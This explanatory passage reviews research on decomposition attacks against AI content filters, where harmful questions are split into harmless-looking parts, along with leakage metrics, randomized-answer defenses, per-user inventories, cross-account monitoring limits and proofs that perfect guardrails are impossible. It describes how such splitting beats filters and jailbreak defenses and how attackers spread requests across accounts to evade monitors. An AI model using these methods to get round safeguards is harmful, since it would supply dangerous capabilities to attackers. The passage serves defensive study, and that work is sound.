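Glukhov and colleagues also described a problem with every filter that judges one exchange at a time. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something harmful. The filter has no disguise to detect, and each answer may be one the model should give.

They noted that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, and someone who knows that much may not need the model. Later work suggests that another model can supply some of this knowledge. In Brown and colleagues' study of distributed attacks, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks by itself. When it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which received only ordinary-looking pieces of the work, it solved between 36.7% and 40% of them.

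In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much models reveal this way. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-protected models refused. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts of each question. Using those answers, a weak model got 50.6% of the original questions right, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak.

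Part of the 50.6% comes from lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. The advantage of splitting a question over using a jailbreak also depended on how well the model resisted jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting. Splitting therefore matters most for models whose other safeguards work well.

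### Measuring leaked information

If every answer is harmless, an attack success rate based on single answers will miss the harm. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the answers help a person find the forbidden one:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before is the probability the person gives to the correct answer before reading the model's replies, and p_after is the probability afterward. The logarithm measures how many times more confident the person has become. It is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% as for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because both are ninefold, but the second rise is of little use. Multiplying by p_after separates the two cases. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

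Glukhov and colleagues used this measure to test a model with Llama Guard 3 filtering both its requests and its answers. Two smaller models each had to answer biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard considered unsafe. In biology, asking for the information in harmless-looking parts leaked 0.95 on average with one small model and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an automated jailbreak. This method also set off the filters less often than the jailbreak. In chemistry, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the small models.

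The measure also gives an operator something to limit. If no single answer can leak more than ε on average, then k answers can leak at most

k × ε + D

where D accounts for connections between the answers and is zero when they are independent in the required sense. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the operator has to make ε smaller as k grows.

Glukhov and colleagues propose doing this by answering at random. The system gives the model's real answer with probability

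s = ε / (largest average leak from one answer)

or always, if that ratio is above 1, and otherwise returns an empty reply. Suppose that the largest leak is 0.5 and the operator will accept a total of 1 over 100 questions (invented figures, with D equal to zero). Then ε is 0.01, s is 0.02, and the system answers 2% of questions. Its usefulness to honest users also falls to 2% of what it was, because the system can't tell them from attackers.

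They also prove a limit that holds for any system that bounds leakage, not only those that randomize replies. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what an attacker wants to know, or if the answers also make attackers more confident of harmless conclusions. This limit mainly affects people such as vaccine researchers, whose questions overlap with an attacker's, and an operator could leave the rest of the service unrestricted. Calculating the largest possible leak means considering every possible question and what every attacker might already know, so the bound is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for running a filter.

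Glukhov and colleagues hope for a shift from judging single answers to limiting what all the answers reveal together, similar to an earlier shift in privacy research. Organisations used to protect people in published data by removing their names, until researchers showed that combinations of other details could still identify them. Cryptographers then developed differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person.

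### Tracking users over time

An operator that remembers what each user has received can look for harmful combinations. *Magnet* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the answers from each session and marks which items on a fixed list of capabilities they supplied. The system merges these marks into one inventory per user, so delays and harmless questions between requests make no difference. But the inventory only grows, so a programmer who uses the service for years could collect the same items as an attacker. The operator would therefore need a way to judge what the collection is for.

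An attacker can also spread requests across many accounts. Monitors that link activity across accounts help, but they can't always detect this. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which studies the copying of a model by collecting its answers, proves that no monitor that sees only the requests can separate the attacker's traffic from that of ordinary users if both have exactly the same statistical pattern. The paper cites a case, reported by Anthropic, in which a reselling service sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day.

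A provider could instead slow down a suspicious group of accounts and see whether the work moves to other accounts. In tests, this wrongly implicated an honest team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The proof is less discouraging about detecting harmful projects than about detecting copying, because the parts of a project share a subject that a monitor can look for.

### Limiting access and accepting some risk

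Glukhov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that operators should treat filtering as a computer security problem, which means expecting some attacks to succeed and limiting the damage. Among other measures, they suggested access control, which gives trusted users and programs more freedom than unknown ones, as verified access to Claude Mythos does. Access control reduces the number of people who can gather the pieces.

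NIST, the US standards institute, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical systems, but it does not show attackers how to find the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates and plans for quick recovery. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

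Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out more precisely when a perfect filter is possible. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect output filter exists only when a program can always determine whether a text breaks the rule. A program can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against all code that would do harm when run, because no program can predict what every other program will do. For such a rule, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

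A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still rarely be wrong. If it misjudged one text of each possible length, it would make infinitely many mistakes, but only one among the 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters. Real answers have a maximum length, and within any fixed length a perfect filter exists in principle, though it might take far too long to run. Amer and colleagues therefore say that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate and doesn't show that filters are ineffective. They also say that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees each action of a running program and can stop the program in time. For AI agents, this favours controlling what an agent does over predicting the effects of the text it writes.

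Where perfection is impossible, Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule specify an acceptable error rate, the expected use and attackers, and who reviews the mistakes. For example, an operator might promise that a filter will miss at most one in 1,000 plain harmful requests and wrongly block at most one in 2,000 harmless ones, and that a team of experts will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak (these figures are invented). Testers could check each part of that promise, but no amount of testing could confirm that a filter never fails.
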